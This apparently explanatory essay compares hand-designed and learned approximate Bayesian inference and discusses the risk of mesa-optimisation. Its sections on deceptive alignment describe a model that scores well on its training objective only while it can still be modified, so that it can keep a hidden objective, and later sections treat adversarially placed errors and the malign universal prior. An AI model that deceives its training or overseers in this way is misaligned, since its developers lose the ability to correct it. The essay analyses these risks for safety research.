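# Hand-engineered and learned approximate inference as sources of mesa-optimisation

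## Bayesian inference, its approximation, and objectives inside models

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each of a set of possible explanations and revises those probabilities in the light of data. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so people approximate it in one of two ways. In hand-designed inference, people write every step of the approximation and can analyse it mathematically. In amortised inference, people train a neural network once on many examples, and it then maps new data to an approximate answer in a single pass.

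AI safety researchers worry that training might produce a network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective nobody chose. Whether this risk applies to amortised inference but not to hand-designed inference depends on what each kind of inference does and on what "an objective" means.

### Bayes' rule and a running example

Write x for an explanation and d for the data. The prior p(x) is the probability of x before the data arrive. The likelihood p(d | x) is the probability of seeing d if x were true. The posterior p(x | d) is the probability of x afterwards, and Bayes' rule gives it:

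p(x | d) = p(d | x) · p(x) / p(d), where p(d) = ∫ p(d | x) · p(x) dx

The denominator p(d) adds up the probability of the data over every possible explanation. It makes the posterior sum to one, and it causes most of the computational difficulty.

Suppose an object is on a straight track with a sensor at position zero. The sensor measures the object's distance, with a standard error of one metre, but not its direction. If the sensor reads 4 metres, the likelihood has two equal peaks, at −4 and 4, so the reading doesn't determine which side of the sensor the object is on.

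The prior can. Suppose that the object is on the left 70% of the time, and that within each side every position out to 100 metres is equally likely. The prior density is then 0.007 per metre on the left and 0.003 on the right. Multiplying by the likelihood leaves a bell curve on each side, one with total weight 0.007 and the other with 0.003. Their sum, 0.01, is p(d), and dividing by it gives

p(x | d = 4) = 0.7·N(−4, 1) + 0.3·N(4, 1)

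where N(m, 1) is the bell curve (normal distribution) with mean m and variance 1. (Strictly, each bell stops at zero, four standard deviations from its centre, which removes about three parts in 100,000.) The 70:30 split comes entirely from the prior, and more readings from the same spot would never change it.

This posterior is hard to summarise. Its mean is 0.7·(−4) + 0.3·4 = −1.6, but the probability that the object is within a metre of that point is only about 6%.

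To judge an approximation one needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) · log[q(x) / p(x)] dx

This is the average of the log-ratio of the two densities over draws from q. It is zero only when q and p agree, and it is not symmetric. If q keeps only the left-hand bell, N(−4, 1), then KL(q ‖ p) is log(1/0.7), about 0.36, because draws from q almost never land where the two densities differ badly. But KL(p ‖ q) is about 9.0, because 30% of draws from the true posterior land near 4, where q has almost no probability. The same mistake looks minor or severe depending on the direction, so procedures that minimise different directions will make different errors.

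### Why people approximate

A computer can calculate p(d) instantly when there is one unknown on a track, but with 100 yes-or-no unknowns the sum has more than 10^30 terms. Algebra can shorten the sum for some models, but there is good reason to think it cannot do so for all of them.

A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node per variable, arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities at each node. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) gives the classic proof that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore also solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that inference is this hard because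 a Bayesian network can encode satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Each logical variable becomes a fair coin flip, and further nodes work out the formula step by step, with no randomness. The probability that the last node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^n, for n variables, so it is above zero exactly when a solution exists.

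*Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) shows that approximate inference is also hard in general. It considers two standards for estimating a true probability p. An absolute approximation lies within ε of p, and a relative approximation lies between p/(1+ε) and p(1+ε). Reaching either standard is NP-hard, and even a fast randomised algorithm that usually succeeds would contradict what most theorists firmly believe about computation. The relative case is easy to see in the coin-and-formula network. The only relative approximation to zero is zero, so even a very loose one would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

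These are worst-case results, and the worst cases depend on probabilities near 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, gave a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. As Huggins describes the condition, the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability that a variable's parents can give to each of its values must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. Logic gates violate this condition because their probabilities are 0 and 1.

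So an approximate method has to exploit features of the problems it will meet, and it will do badly on others. This also applies to a trained network, because it does a limited amount of arithmetic on new data, and nobody expects that arithmetic to solve the worst cases.

### Who chose the steps

The line between hand-designed and amortised inference is easiest to draw by asking who chose the steps that run on new data.

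Variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk that visits explanations in proportion to their posterior probability. Particle filters keep a population of weighted guesses and update it as data arrive. In each method, people wrote the rule that the computer follows to turn a reading of 4 into an answer, even though nobody foresaw the numbers it would produce.

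With an amortised network, people choose the architecture, the loss and the training data. For the sensor, they would draw a position from the prior, simulate a reading, adjust the network's weights so that its output better fits the position, and repeat this many thousands of times. How the network processes a real reading then depends on its weights, which nobody wrote. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, explain that this approach takes a lot of computation up front but very little for each later answer. They also note that MCMC has well-understood guarantees, while a network becomes less accurate when the data come from a different process than the one it trained on.

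Whether an inference procedure was hand-engineered or learned is a separate question from when the computation happens. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, addresses the second question. It separates systems that compute an answer afresh for each problem from systems that apply a mapping learned beforehand. A system can also compute each answer afresh using a learned procedure. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) observed that networks which go straight from data to an answer fall short of the best answer available to them, and proposed models that refine their estimate in stages, using a method learned in training.

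Mixed systems are common too. *Iterative Amortized Inference: Unifying In-Context Learning and Learned Optimizers* (2025) sorts methods by whether they learn a starting point, the update steps, or the whole mapping from data to prediction. If a network supplies only a starting point and a hand-written procedure does the rest, the system is partly learned and partly hand-designed, so each part has to be assessed separately.

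### Base optimisers, mesa-optimisers and deceptive alignment

The vocabulary for unintended objectives comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Because this definition depends on mechanism, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well. The cap doesn't search for anything; a person did the optimising earlier, when looking for a good design.

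Training a neural network is a search through possible weights. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and the score it optimises, such as a loss or a reward, is the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it searches by is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole trained network, not to a separate agent inside it. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss conditions that favour mesa-optimisers, such as varied tasks and pressure toward compact solutions.

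Their example of a mismatch is an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score in those mazes. In an environment with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different behaviour. They call a mesa-optimiser "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

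Deceptive alignment is a special case in which the mesa-optimiser has a different objective from the base objective, has a model of the base objective, and scores well on it to keep training from changing its own. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where training rewards reaching corner A, but the mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Only the first two runs can lead to a modification, and a visit to B in either would permanently change the objective to reaching A. The mesa-optimiser therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in the first two runs and B in the rest, but only once if it goes to B immediately.

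"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes three conditions for deceptive alignment. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it covers later runs. The mesa-optimiser must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. A network whose objective covers only its current output fails the first condition, which matters a good deal for inference.

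### Optimising, erring and having an aim

Three things run together easily in this subject: running an optimisation algorithm, making errors, and having an objective about the world.

A variational method searches through simple distributions for one with a low KL divergence, so it is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but not a mesa-optimiser, because people wrote it. More importantly, its objective concerns the fit between two distributions. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection, which can try, score and discard options so that only the final choice counts, from control, which acts along a single path through the world, where each move affects what it can do next. A thermostat controls without searching, while a chess program does both, because it searches through moves in order to win a real game. Ordinary approximate inference is selection, and it does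 not score a distribution by what will happen once somebody acts on it.

The same caution applies to learned systems. A network that had learned to run gradient descent internally to fit a curve would technically count as a mesa-optimiser, but its objective might concern only the fit. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world.

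An MCMC run that starts at −4 and never crosses to the other side will put the object on the left with near-certainty, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. This error is serious, but it does not depend on who uses the answer or for what. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger uses another maze to distinguish failures of skill from failures of objective. A model trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger ones with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model might get lost, or it might find its way expertly to the arrow, and only in the second case has it shown a wrong objective.

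Behaviour is weak evidence that a system has an internal objective. Even a thermostat looks as if it pursues a temperature. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, ran mostly on a collection of heuristics, with no coherent internal goal of winning.

An unintended objective is worse than ordinary inaccuracy because of where the errors fall. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that rare mistakes can be catastrophic if they are "selected adversarially rather than distributed randomly". Suppose a vehicle steers by the track sensor, and the inference system is wrong on one reading in a million. If those readings fall at random, most of the errors do no harm. If they are the readings on which a wrong answer sends the vehicle off the end of the track, every error does so, even though the average error is the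 same. Demski uses "malign hypothesis" for a hypothesis that produces catastrophic output, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimiser in any formal sense. The kind that matters most for inference predicts well until a wrong prediction serves an aim of its own.

### Where an unintended objective could enter

Demski's argument for taking this seriously is that a rich enough space of hypotheses contains some malign ones, a powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well, and some of the malign ones will score very well. John Wentworth, commenting on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, replied that if the objective, the prior and the data are all right, then the best-scoring answer is good by construction, and the only remaining problem is something that manipulates an imperfect search. Demski rejected that division, answering that somebody has to solve the problem of bad agents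 within a prior, whatever it is called. Their disagreement is partly about labels, but it distinguishes two places where the problem could arise, the prior and the search, and amortised inference adds a third.

**The hypothesis class and prior.** The hypotheses themselves could include something with an aim if they are computer programs rather than, say, positions on a track. Some theories of inference assign a probability to every program. In that case the aim would not come from the approximation, since an exact calculation would give weight to the same programs.

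An approximate inference method examines only some of the hypotheses. If a hypothesis could affect which candidates the method examines or keeps, it might have more influence than its posterior probability warrants.

When a network is trained to perform inference, the base optimiser searches over the network's weights, and therefore over possible inference procedures rather than explanations of the data. Even if the explanations are harmless, such as positions on a track, the network that maps readings to positions could in principle contain a search for something else.

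In the sensor example, a hand-written inference method cannot store an unintended objective, while a large network can, though training may never put one there. This difference shrinks when the explanations are programs, because a network that perfectly reproduced the posterior would also reproduce whatever the malign programs in that posterior contribute to the predictions.

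## How variational methods, MCMC and particle filters work, and what is proved about them

People trust hand-written inference methods in large part because they can follow them line by line. Variational methods, MCMC and particle filters each have a theorem supporting them as well. But each can give a badly wrong answer on an ordinary problem, including the track sensor problem, without contradicting its theorem, so the theorems' conditions matter as much as their conclusions.

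### Variational inference

Variational inference turns inference into optimisation. People choose a family of simple distributions, such as all bell curves, and a computer looks for the member q with the smallest KL(q ‖ p) to the posterior. The formula for that divergence contains the posterior, and therefore p(d), which is the very quantity nobody can compute. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, show the way round this. Expanding the divergence splits off p(d) as a separate term:

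log p(d) = KL(q ‖ p(x | d)) + ELBO(q), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x, d)] − E_q[log q(x)]

Here E_q is an average over draws from q, and p(x, d) is the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to compute. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising ELBO(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount. ELBO(q) never exceeds log p(d), because a KL divergence is never negative. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", where "evidence" is the statisticians' name for p(d).

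On the track, the two bell curves have weights 0.007 and 0.003 before division by p(d). The ELBO of N(−4, 1) is log 0.007, or −4.96, and that of N(4, 1) is log 0.003, or −5.81. A computer can rank the two without knowing p(d). In this small problem p(d) is known, and its logarithm is −4.61, so the two divergences are 0.36 and 1.20 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give).

A wide bell curve with the posterior's mean and standard deviation, −1.6 and 3.8, has a KL(q ‖ p) of about 2.1, worse than either narrow curve, because it puts a lot of probability on the empty stretch around zero. The ranking reverses for KL(p ‖ q), which is about 0.7 for the wide curve and 9.0 for the narrow one on the left. Variational inference normally minimises KL(q ‖ p), so the best single bell curve puts the object on the left with near-certainty and ignores the 30% probability that it is on the right. A search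 that starts near 4 will do even worse, because N(4, 1) is a local optimum and small adjustments to it only increase the divergence.

With many unknowns, the usual choice is the mean-field family, which treats all the unknowns as independent:

q(x) = q₁(x₁) · q₂(x₂) · … · q_k(x_k)

Coordinate ascent improves one factor at a time while holding the rest fixed. The best choice for factor j is

q_j(x_j) ∝ exp( E[ log p(x_j | all the other unknowns, d) ] )

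where the average is over the current factors for the other unknowns. To see why, regard the ELBO as a function of q_j alone. It is then a constant minus the KL divergence between q_j and the right-hand side, so it is highest when the two are equal. No update can lower the ELBO, and the procedure climbs until it reaches a local maximum.

Suppose that one badly calibrated sensor locates two objects, and that the posterior gives each position a standard deviation of one metre, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If positions are measured from their posterior means and the current factor for the second object has mean m, the update for the first object gives a normal distribution with mean 0.9·m and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Updating the second object multiplies the mean by 0.9 again, so the error in the means shrinks towards zero by 19% in each round. Each variance reaches 0.19 at its first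 update and stays there, although the correct value is 1. As a result, a 95% interval computed from a factor will contain the true position only about 61% of the time. Blei and colleagues attribute the underestimated variances to the direction of the divergence. KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalises placing mass where the posterior has almost none, and independent factors with the correct variances would do that.

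Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, proved that the variational posterior nevertheless concentrates on the true parameter value as observations accumulate. Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters and, if needed, one hidden variable per observation. The posterior's shape approaches the member of the variational family closest in KL divergence to a particular normal distribution. This shape is correct if the family contains all normal distributions and the variational treatment of the hidden variables introduces no error. A mean-field family gives the correct centre but too little spread, as in the two-object example.

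The theorem has three conditions. The prior must be smooth, and positive around the true value. There must be statistical tests that, with enough data, distinguish the true value from every value more than some fixed distance away. The log-likelihood, or its variational substitute, must be approximately quadratic near the true value. The track sensor violates the second condition because positions −4 and 4 produce identical readings, so more data cannot distinguish them.

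It is also a theorem about growing data, not growing computation, and it describes the best-scoring member of the family, which coordinate ascent may not find. When Blei and colleagues fitted a mixture model to images from ten random starting points, the ten runs ended at ten different values of the ELBO. (People put up with this for the speed. On a similar task with ten thousand images, coordinate ascent was orders of magnitude faster than a modern MCMC sampler.)

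Dropping a mode is the more dangerous error, and mean-field fits provably must sometimes make it. Suppose a second object sits on a parallel track, and the two are always on the same side, left with probability 0.7. A product distribution that puts each object on the left with probability 0.7 gives 42% of its probability to their being on opposite sides. The posterior gives that no probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. The divergence is finite only for product distributions that put both objects on the left with probability 1, or both on the right. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) shows that restricting the fit to a part of the posterior with weight w adds −log w to the divergence, which for the left is the same 0.36 as before. If each part is itself a product distribution, the best fit keeps whichever has more than half the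 weight.

Their main theorem extends this to parts that overlap slightly, and it holds for every optimal fit, so a better optimiser won't help. The theorem requires the parts to be separated along at least two coordinates. One object on one track has only one coordinate, so the mean-field assumption restricts nothing there, and the fit misses the right-hand mode because it was chosen to be a single bell curve.

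A richer variational family doesn't always prevent mode collapse, because the optimisation can fail even when the family contains a perfect fit. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) shows this by tracking gradient-based fitting when both the target and the family are mixtures of Gaussians. The fit can collapse either because the means of several components move to the same mode or because the weight of one component shrinks to zero.

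### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The most widely used recipe for MCMC's random walk is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, describe as follows. From the current position x, draw a proposal y from some convenient distribution q(x → y). Move to y with probability

α(x → y) = min{ 1, [p(y | d) · q(y → x)] / [p(x | d) · q(x → y)] }

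and otherwise stay at x, counting it once more. The posterior enters only as a ratio, so p(d) cancels and nobody has to compute it.

This acceptance rule makes the chain satisfy detailed balance:

p(x | d) · P(x → y) = p(y | d) · P(y → x)

where P(x → y) is the chance of proposing y from x and then accepting it. Both sides equal the smaller of p(x | d)·q(x → y) and p(y | d)·q(y → x), so they equal each other. If a crowd of walkers already had the posterior distribution, as many would move from x to y at each step as from y to x, and the distribution would stay as it was.

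Suppose the proposal on the track flips the sign of the position. For a move from left to right, the ratio of posteriors is 0.3/0.7, so the chain accepts 43% of the time. It always accepts the move back. The flow is therefore 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.3 to the right and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the left.

Detailed balance shows that each step of the chain leaves the posterior unchanged, but not that the chain converges to it. Roberts and Rosenthal give the standard convergence theorem, which measures distance in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the chain leaves the posterior unchanged, can eventually reach every region of positive probability, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, then the distance between its distribution and the posterior tends to zero from almost every starting point. These conditions are mild, and any chain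 that proposes bell-curve steps on the track meets them, because such a step has some chance of landing in any region.

The theorem gives no rate. In practice, the quantity of interest is the mixing time, which *Log-concave sampling* (Dwivedi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines as the smallest number of steps, from a given starting distribution, after which the distance from the target is at most δ. Useful bounds on it exist mainly for log-concave targets, whose log-density curves downward everywhere and so has a single peak. Let the curvature lie between m and L, let κ = L/m, which is large when the peak is a long thin ridge, and let k be the number of unknowns.

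Dwivedi and colleagues study a sampler that uses the slope of the log-density to direct its proposals toward higher density. If it starts from a distribution that resembles the target, it needs at most κ·k·log(1/δ) steps, up to a constant factor. The best earlier bound for the same sampler without the accept-or-reject step was κ²·k/δ², because that version converges to a slightly wrong distribution unless its steps are very small. Judging by these bounds, the accept-or-reject step makes the sampler both more accurate and faster.

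*Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains* (Andrieu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves finite-time bounds for the plain random walk, with every constant given. The bounds are on the spectral gap γ, where a suitable measure of the distance to the target is multiplied by at most 1 − γ at each step. Even for a very simple target, a single bell curve in one dimension, the step size that maximises the lower bound only places γ between 0.000036 and 0.25. The chain could therefore need anywhere from about 4 to about 28,000 steps to shrink the error by a factor of e, although Andrieu and colleagues suspect that their lower bound is too pessimistic by a few orders of magnitude.

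The track posterior has two peaks, so it is not log-concave. The density at zero is about 2,100 times lower than at −4, and a chain that moves in small steps has to pass through this low-density region to get from one peak to the other. With steps of standard deviation 0.5 metres, a chain that has settled on the left crosses zero roughly once in 20,000 steps. After 1,000 steps from −4, it has almost certainly visited only the left side, and its distance from the posterior is still above 0.25. The convergence theorem applies to this chain, so it will eventually reproduce the 70:30 split.

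More data make this problem worse. Four readings that average 4 metres halve the standard deviation of each bell curve to half a metre, and the density at zero is then lower than the main peak by a factor of about 5 × 10^13. The sampler's wait to cross zero, previously an inconvenience, becomes too long to be practical.

Longer steps would fix the problem on a one-dimensional track, but not in many dimensions, where nearly every long step lands somewhere improbable. Andrieu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the spectral gap. For a single standard bell curve in 50 dimensions, with steps of standard deviation 8 in each dimension, the bound is about 10^−45.

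*Rapid mixing in unimodal landscapes and efficient simulated annealing for multimodal distributions* (Jonasson and Magnusson, 2021) studies random walks on a grid with n points along each side, with target distributions that sharpen as n grows. If the target has one peak and meets mild regularity conditions, the walk mixes in on the order of n·log n steps. With several peaks, the mixing time is exponential in n, but an annealing schedule that starts with a flattened target and gradually sharpens it needs only about n² steps.

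*Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets* (Qin, 2026) shows that the random walk's mixing time on a row of p equally weighted bumps, with neighbours at most a distance κ apart, is at most a multiple of p³·exp(Lκ²/4). The bound therefore stays manageable for a long row of overlapping bumps, but grows very quickly as the gap between neighbours widens. For two standard bell curves 8 metres apart, the exponential factor alone is about 9 million, whereas one crossing on the sensor problem takes about 20,000 steps. An upper bound of this kind is safe to rely on, but it isn't a practical guide to how long to run the chain.

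People can often repair a chain once they understand why it gets stuck. Mixing the sign-flipping proposal into the random walk solves the sensor problem quickly, since each flip multiplies the error in the left–right split by 3/7 and five flips reduce it to under 2% of its initial size. This works because the algorithm's designer knew about the symmetry. Tempering is a more general method that also runs the chain on flattened versions of the posterior. Raising the track density to the power 1/8 reduces the drop between the main peak and zero from a factor of 2,100 to 2.6. Qin notes that for suitable mixtures tempering can reduce the dependence on the distance between modes from exponential to a power of its logarithm. The acceptance rule also places few restrictions on the proposal, which could even come from a trained network.

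### Particle filters

Particle filters suit data that arrive one reading at a time. Suppose the object on the track drifts a little every second and the sensor takes a reading every second. The filter holds a population of N candidate positions, the particles. Chopin (2004), in *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods*, sets out a general version of the cycle it repeats:

1. Propose. Move each particle at random, for example by the amount that the model of the object's drift prescribes.
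2. Weight. Give each particle a weight proportional to the target density divided by the density from which the proposals came. If the proposals follow the model of the drift, the weight is just the likelihood of the new reading at that position.
3. Resample. Draw N particles from the population, each in proportion to its weight, and reset the weights to be equal. Heavy particles get several copies, and light ones mostly disappear (a form of selection, though the survivors here are only numbers).

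A particle filter estimates any quantity, such as the probability that the object is on the left, by taking the weighted average of that quantity over the particles. It is better to compute this average before resampling, because resampling only adds noise to the current estimate.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the particles start as draws from the prior, with about seven per metre on the left and three per metre on the right. A reading of 4 metres gives significant weight only to particles near −4 or 4. The number of particles that contribute meaningfully to the estimate is commonly measured by the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 35 here. The estimated probability of "left" will typically miss 0.7 by about 0.08. Quadrupling the number of particles would halve that error.

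The halving is an instance of Chopin's theorem. For a fixed time t, as N grows,

√N · (estimate − true posterior average) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V_t

so the error shrinks like 1/√N. Pierre Del Moral and Alice Guionnet had proved a central limit theorem for particle filters in 1999, and Chopin's version covers most of the variants in use. The main condition is that the weights are not too wild: they need a finite moment of order slightly above two, which holds whenever there is an upper limit on the weight function. The theorem covers resampling by independent draws, and also a less noisy scheme that first copies each particle as many whole times as its weight entitles it to.

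The constant V_t can be large and can grow with time. Chopin examines three cases. If the filter never resamples, the ratio between the weights of two particles tends to grow or shrink exponentially, and a few particles soon hold nearly all the weight. If the unknowns are fixed quantities, such as calibration offsets, and the filter only copies old guesses, V_t grows like t^(k/2), where k is the number of unknowns. If the filter tracks a moving state, V_t stays bounded provided that the state's dependence on its past fades quickly, in the sense that any position can lead to any other with comparable probability. Chopin calls assumptions like this unrealistic when the range of states is unlimited.

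The track sensor violates them, because an object on the left tends to stay there. As long as the object stays away from zero, the readings give no evidence about which side it is on, so the 70:30 split ought to persist. But resampling is random, and the share of particles on the left changes slightly each round until one side has none. With 1,000 particles of equal weight and independent draws, this takes about 1,200 rounds on average, and unequal weights make it happen sooner. The left-hand group survives 70% of the time, but which group survives is independent of where the object is. Once one side is empty, the filter assigns all its probability to the other, and it is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The theorem still holds, because it applies to a fixed time as N grows.

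High dimension is the other standard cause of failure. One reading reduced the effective number of particles from 1,000 to about 35, or 3.5%. With ten objects on independent tracks, each with its own sensor, a particle is useful only if it is close to a plausible position for all ten, so the effective fraction falls to 0.035 to the tenth power. It would take about 3 × 10^14 particles to get an effective number of one. Proposals that use the new reading to place the particles, rather than only to weight them, help a great deal when they can be constructed.

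Chopin advises running about ten independent filters and checking how much their estimates differ. This takes no more computation than one filter with ten times as many particles, and the average of the ten estimates is about as accurate. On the track, it would reveal that the filters had each lost a side, since some would end up on the left and others on the right.

### What "provable behaviour" amounts to

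These theorems about hand-designed inference establish a few properties, some stronger than others, but none of them guarantees that the answer to a particular problem is accurate.

People chose the meaning of every number these methods store. The state of an MCMC chain on the track is one position, a particle filter holds positions and weights, and a variational fit holds a mean and a variance. Printing these numbers can reveal problems, such as a chain that has spent its whole run between −7 and −1. Printing a trained network's weights would be much less informative.

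With MCMC and particle filters, more computation also improves the answer on the particular data set being analysed. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that the total variation distance between the chain's distribution and the posterior never increases from one step to the next, though it may shrink very slowly for a long time, as in the sensor example. A particle filter uses the extra computation to run more particles, and its typical error falls in proportion to 1/√N when the number of particles N is large.

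A fixed variational family has no comparable guarantee. Once the optimiser has found N(−4, 1), running it longer leaves the divergence at 0.36 nats, and only a different family or a different method can reduce it. This is why researchers treat long MCMC runs as the reference. In *Divide-and-conquer*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fit a model of human decision-making. They checked the networks against MCMC throughout and called MCMC the "gold standard" of Bayesian inference.

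The form of the error is also known in advance. Mean-field fits are too narrow and tend to keep only one mode. An MCMC chain misses regions that lie beyond areas of low density. A particle filter's estimates are noisy, and its particles lose variety over time. These errors depend on the shape of the posterior, the algorithm's settings and the random numbers, not on how the answer will be used.

The convergence guarantees are weakest on running time. Dwivedi and colleagues observe that the older results, though helpful for insight, "do not provide user-friendly rates of convergence". Newer bounds do, but they require constants such as m and L, which are rarely available for a complicated posterior, and often a starting distribution close to the target distribution. *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling* (2021) notes that exact mixing times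 have been hard to establish even in simple settings. The difficulty is partly inherent, because Dagum and Luby's hardness result all but rules out a small bound on running time that holds for every posterior.

In practice, people use diagnostics to decide when to stop. The usual one is to start several chains in different places and check whether they agree. On the track, four small-step chains that start from random draws from the prior will all begin on the same side about 25% of the time. They will then agree with one another but be wrong about the split, and their output won't reveal the error. Someone who knows that the sensor can't distinguish left from right will catch it, because they will know to start chains on both sides.

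With enough computation, MCMC and particle filters are guaranteed to get as close as one likes to the posterior, but there is no general way to tell how much computation is enough. The guarantee holds whatever hypotheses the posterior contains.

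## How hand-designed inference can still carry an unintended objective

A long enough MCMC run will reproduce the weight of a malign hypothesis as accurately as that of any other. The best-known argument that such hypotheses could have significant weight doesn't depend on a neural network. It concerns a theory of ideal prediction whose hypotheses are computer programs. Another argument, which also doesn't depend on a neural network, is that an imperfect search might strengthen whatever happens to steer it, even if all the hypotheses are harmless.

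### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The theory is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are programs that print strings of symbols. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior) gives a string s the weight

M(s) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with s

so each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. The probability that 0101 continues with a 1 is M(01011) divided by the sum of M(01010) and M(01011).

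*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior. No algorithm can compute it, and it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. People still study it as a model of how a predictor with unlimited computation would behave.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this ideal predictor would be open to manipulation. Mark Xu sets out the full argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The prior counts a program's length but not its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that describes only the Earth, because the universe's starting conditions are simpler. Xu considers several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person's surroundings, and another simulates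 our universe and picks out the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and prints what the typist does in their simulation.

Roundabout programs like this can be the shortest available. Xu illustrates this with a joke language, python^10, which ignores any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that executes quoted text. The resulting program loses any safety feature that python^10 has but Python lacks.

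Suppose the other universe has simple laws and runs for a very long time. Intelligent beings may evolve in it and work out that their universe is a short program. They would then know that events around them affect the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. If they wanted to influence that person's decisions, they could make those events match the person's observations so that their program kept its weight. They could then cause a false prediction when an important decision depended on it.

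Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The rules take 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that sets which cell to read and how often, for a total of 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has demonstrated a pattern that produces intelligence. By comparison, Xu thinks it takes at least a megabyte to single out the situation of someone making an important decision with this prior.

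The simulated beings would also have an advantage over an ordinary physical theory, because they need to predict well only where somebody is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the beings' weight by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

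### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn malign without extra code for the turn, because the beings decide on it themselves and their decision follows from the laws of their universe. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than an honest one, which would therefore outweigh it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds that a program predicting a world that contains people has to describe goals and planning anyway. Demski also suggests that a short string of injected code might convert any honest program into a malign one. If the string were 10 bits long, the honest version would be favoured by only about 1,000 to 1.

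Xu doubts that civilisations with different goals would cancel out one another's manipulation, because weight falls exponentially with length, so a single simple universe might dominate. A hundred equally matched civilisations could also take turns, each acting with a probability of 1%.

A more technical objection is that the beings, however intelligent, could not deliberately control the machine's output because they would not know which of their actions affect it. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, does its calculations on work tapes and writes its answers to a separate output tape that it never reads back. Simulated beings would live on the work tapes, so they could not learn from observation which events in their world reach the output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work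 tapes and an input tape. In each of 80 situations, this machine could write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which gives 3^80 (about 10^38) possible output rules that all look the same from inside.

In the discussion below that essay, Christiano replied that an honest hypothesis has the same difficulty. It must contain a rule that picks out the observer's data, such as the magnetisation of part of a moving hard drive on Earth, from everything else in the universe, and that rule is also long. The beings only have to produce signals that more of the possible rules would pick up. They could try many signals at once, including unusually violent physics experiments and star-sized clumps of matter. The critic answered that effort doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the rule. Nobody has counted the rules on either side, so the exchange ended with two opposed estimates.

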